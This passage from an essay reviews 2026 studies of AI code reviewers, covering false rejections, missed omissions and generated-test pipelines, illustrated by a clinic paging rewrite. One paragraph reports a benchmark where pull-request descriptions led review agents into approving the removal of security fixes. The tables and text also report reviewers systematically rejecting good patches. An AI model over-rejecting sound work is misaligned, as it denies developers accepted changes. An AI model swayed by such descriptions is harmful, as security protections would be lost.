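| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, most of the reviewers rejected good patches almost as often as defective ones, and Llama rejected good patches more often than defective ones. Their objections were therefore nearly useless as evidence of a defect. Larger models weren't consistently better.

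Most reviewers were almost perfect when given the official test results, but those tests had also determined which patches counted as defective. The last two columns therefore mainly show whether a model can read a test result, which some models couldn't do. The larger Qwen-2.5 often claimed that tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed. Guo and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound, since a team reviewing a new change has no hidden tests.

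The results have two other limits. All six reviewers were older or smaller than the best current models, so a current reviewer might do considerably better. The defect labels also depend on tests from SWE-bench, and an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that some of those tests reject correct solutions. If such a test rejected a correct patch here, Guo and colleagues would have counted the patch as defective, and a reviewer that rightly accepted it would appear to have missed a defect. They also cite studies that found patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

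Other results, though not specific to omissions, also suggest that AI reviewers make both kinds of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic overcorrection when models judge whether code meets its requirements. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round code review, the best model's F1 score for finding defects was only slightly above 0.55.

A pull request's description may also mislead an AI reviewer. Guo and colleagues cite a benchmark by Melo and colleagues in which the text of a pull request led review agents to approve the removal of earlier security fixes. Version A also removes a protection, and its description could make the removal sound routine even if nobody meant to deceive.

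### What people and AI reviewers notice in instruction files

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers on real pull requests, including whether they pointed out missing content. It studied instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work in a project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. These files are prose, not code, so the results are only indirect evidence about the clinic change. But no compiler or ordinary test can show that a needed instruction is missing, much as no existing test shows that the clinic's program doesn't page the doctor.

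People pointed out something missing, such as a rule, command or example that the agent needed, in 24.6% of their comments on these files. AI reviewers did so in 5.4% of theirs. They commented much more often on spelling, formatting and layout (19.0% of comments, compared with 2.8% for people). Yang and colleagues recognised that these differences might reflect what teams had asked the AI reviewers to do, so they also ran a direct test.

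In one study, three AI products had access to the full project as it stood at the time of review. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, raised 3.9% of the 1,912 validated human concerns. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 3.2%, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 1.3%. These models are newer than the reviewers Guo and colleagues tested, so age alone doesn't explain the poor results.

However, the products missed nearly all the concerns that people had raised, whether or not they involved missing content, so this test doesn't show that the products were especially bad at noticing omissions. Of the 648 concerns about missing content, OpenCode raised 27 (4.2%), Claude Code 22 and Codex 5. OpenCode's rate for all concerns was slightly lower, at 3.9%.

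The scoring was also strict, because a product got credit only for raising the same concern as a person, not for other valid objections. A second human reviewer might also have raised few of the first one's concerns, but the study did not test this. Still, the concerns that the products missed were not all trivial. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one product raised.

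Yang and colleagues say that AI reviewers do much better on source code. They cite one benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems in code, and another in which the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%. The clinic change falls between the two settings because it is code, but the rule it breaks concerns how nurses and doctors work, and an AI reviewer can't check that rule against the program.

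### Generated tests as evidence

A generated test could give an AI reviewer something better than a suspicion. Another model writes the test and the computer runs it, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the patch looks. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), which replaced human changes in open-source projects with AI-written ones, notes that a failed fix may go unnoticed because the relevant test doesn't exist. Guo and colleagues tried to supply such tests automatically, in a sequence of four steps:

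1. Reject the attempt if the agent changed nothing.
2. Reject it if a static check, which examines code without running it, finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch. Keep the test only if it fails on the old program because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the new program, accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
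4. If there is still no decision, ask the small Llama model to vote five times. A tie leaves the case undecided.

The third step filters out tests that already pass before the change, because passing them afterwards doesn't show that the patch did anything.

On 121 of the GPT-5.4 attempts, the whole sequence had a catch rate of 76% and an over-rejection rate of 66%. On 59 attempts by an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were 80% and 67%. These rates don't measure the generated tests alone, because the first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. Llama received the other 85 and caused 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections.

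If 10 of a team's next 100 pull requests were defective, at these rates the sequence would catch about 8 of them and reject about 59 of the 90 good ones. Only about one objection in nine would be right. Developers would soon ignore the objections, including the one about the doctor.

The generated tests were more reliable than Llama when they failed. If a test that had passed the filter failed on the new program, the patch was defective 82% of the time. That wasn't decisive, because about 74% of all the patches were defective. If the test passed on the new program, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the patches (32 of 121) were acceptable, so a pass was almost no evidence that the patch was complete. These comparisons are rough, since not every patch got a usable test.

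Guo and colleagues found two kinds of faults in generated tests. Some tests covered only part of the required behaviour, so an incomplete patch passed. Others checked for behaviour that the issue didn't specify, so even the official solution failed.

Chen and colleagues found the second problem on a larger scale. When models wrote whole test suites in a single attempt without extended reasoning, the suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, because the models invented requirements. Extended reasoning reduced the problem for one leading model but not for another. Throwing out every suite that rejected a known correct solution cut false rejections to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

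The models were good at choosing inputs that expose errors but bad at working out the correct results, so many of the discarded suites were worth repairing. Chen and colleagues kept the models' inputs and replaced the expected results with those of a correct program. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught 94% of wrong solutions.

### A test for the unanswered page

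The clinic needs a test like this:

```
send a message about chest pain
leave the nurse's page unanswered
move the test clock forward 10 minutes
check that the supervising doctor received a page
```

A model could plausibly write the first two lines without any information about the clinic, since an unanswered page is an obvious case to test. The last two lines depend on the clinic's rule. A model without that rule might test whether the software pages the nurse again after five minutes. The assistant's five lines would fail that test, which would reveal a real gap, but the complete ten-line program would fail it too, because paging the nurse again isn't what the clinic's rule requires.

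In version B, the model that writes the test would be given the patch and a request to classify messages and page the nurse about urgent ones. It would probably write a test that sends an urgent message and checks that the nurse gets a page. This test would fail on the old program, which has no message service, as the filter requires, and pass on the new one. The sequence would then approve the change without anyone considering the doctor.

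In version A, comparing the new program with the old one can reveal the missing rule. A model could generate many situations, run both programs on each, and report every difference. If a page goes unanswered for long enough in one of these situations, the old program will page the doctor and the new one won't. This works even if nobody knew the rule, but someone must still decide whether the difference was intended.

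Guo and colleagues' filter would discard this useful test because the old program passes it. They designed the filter for patches that should add or fix behaviour. A rewrite should preserve behaviour, so it needs tests that pass on the old program and fail on the new one if any behaviour is missing. A team that adopts generated tests should therefore use both tests that the old program fails and tests that it passes.

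Version B has no old program to compare against, and if the rule is unstated, adding more models won't reveal it. An AI reviewer could still help by asking what should happen when nobody acknowledges a page, instead of guessing the answer and rejecting the change. Monperrus expects developers to spend less time reading code and more time stating requirements precisely enough for agents to follow, and only the clinic's staff can state this one.

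After that, the team could automate much of the checking. They could run the four-line test on every pull request and have an AI reviewer look for the line that pages the doctor, as Fox and colleagues had models look for one fact at a time. A person who has answered the same question forty times may write "yes" without looking out of boredom, which wouldn't happen with an AI reviewer. The team should still try the AI reviewer on complete changes as well as defective ones. The named piece was missing in Guo and colleagues' 15 synthetic cases, so those cases can't show how often a reviewer would object when the page to the doctor is there.
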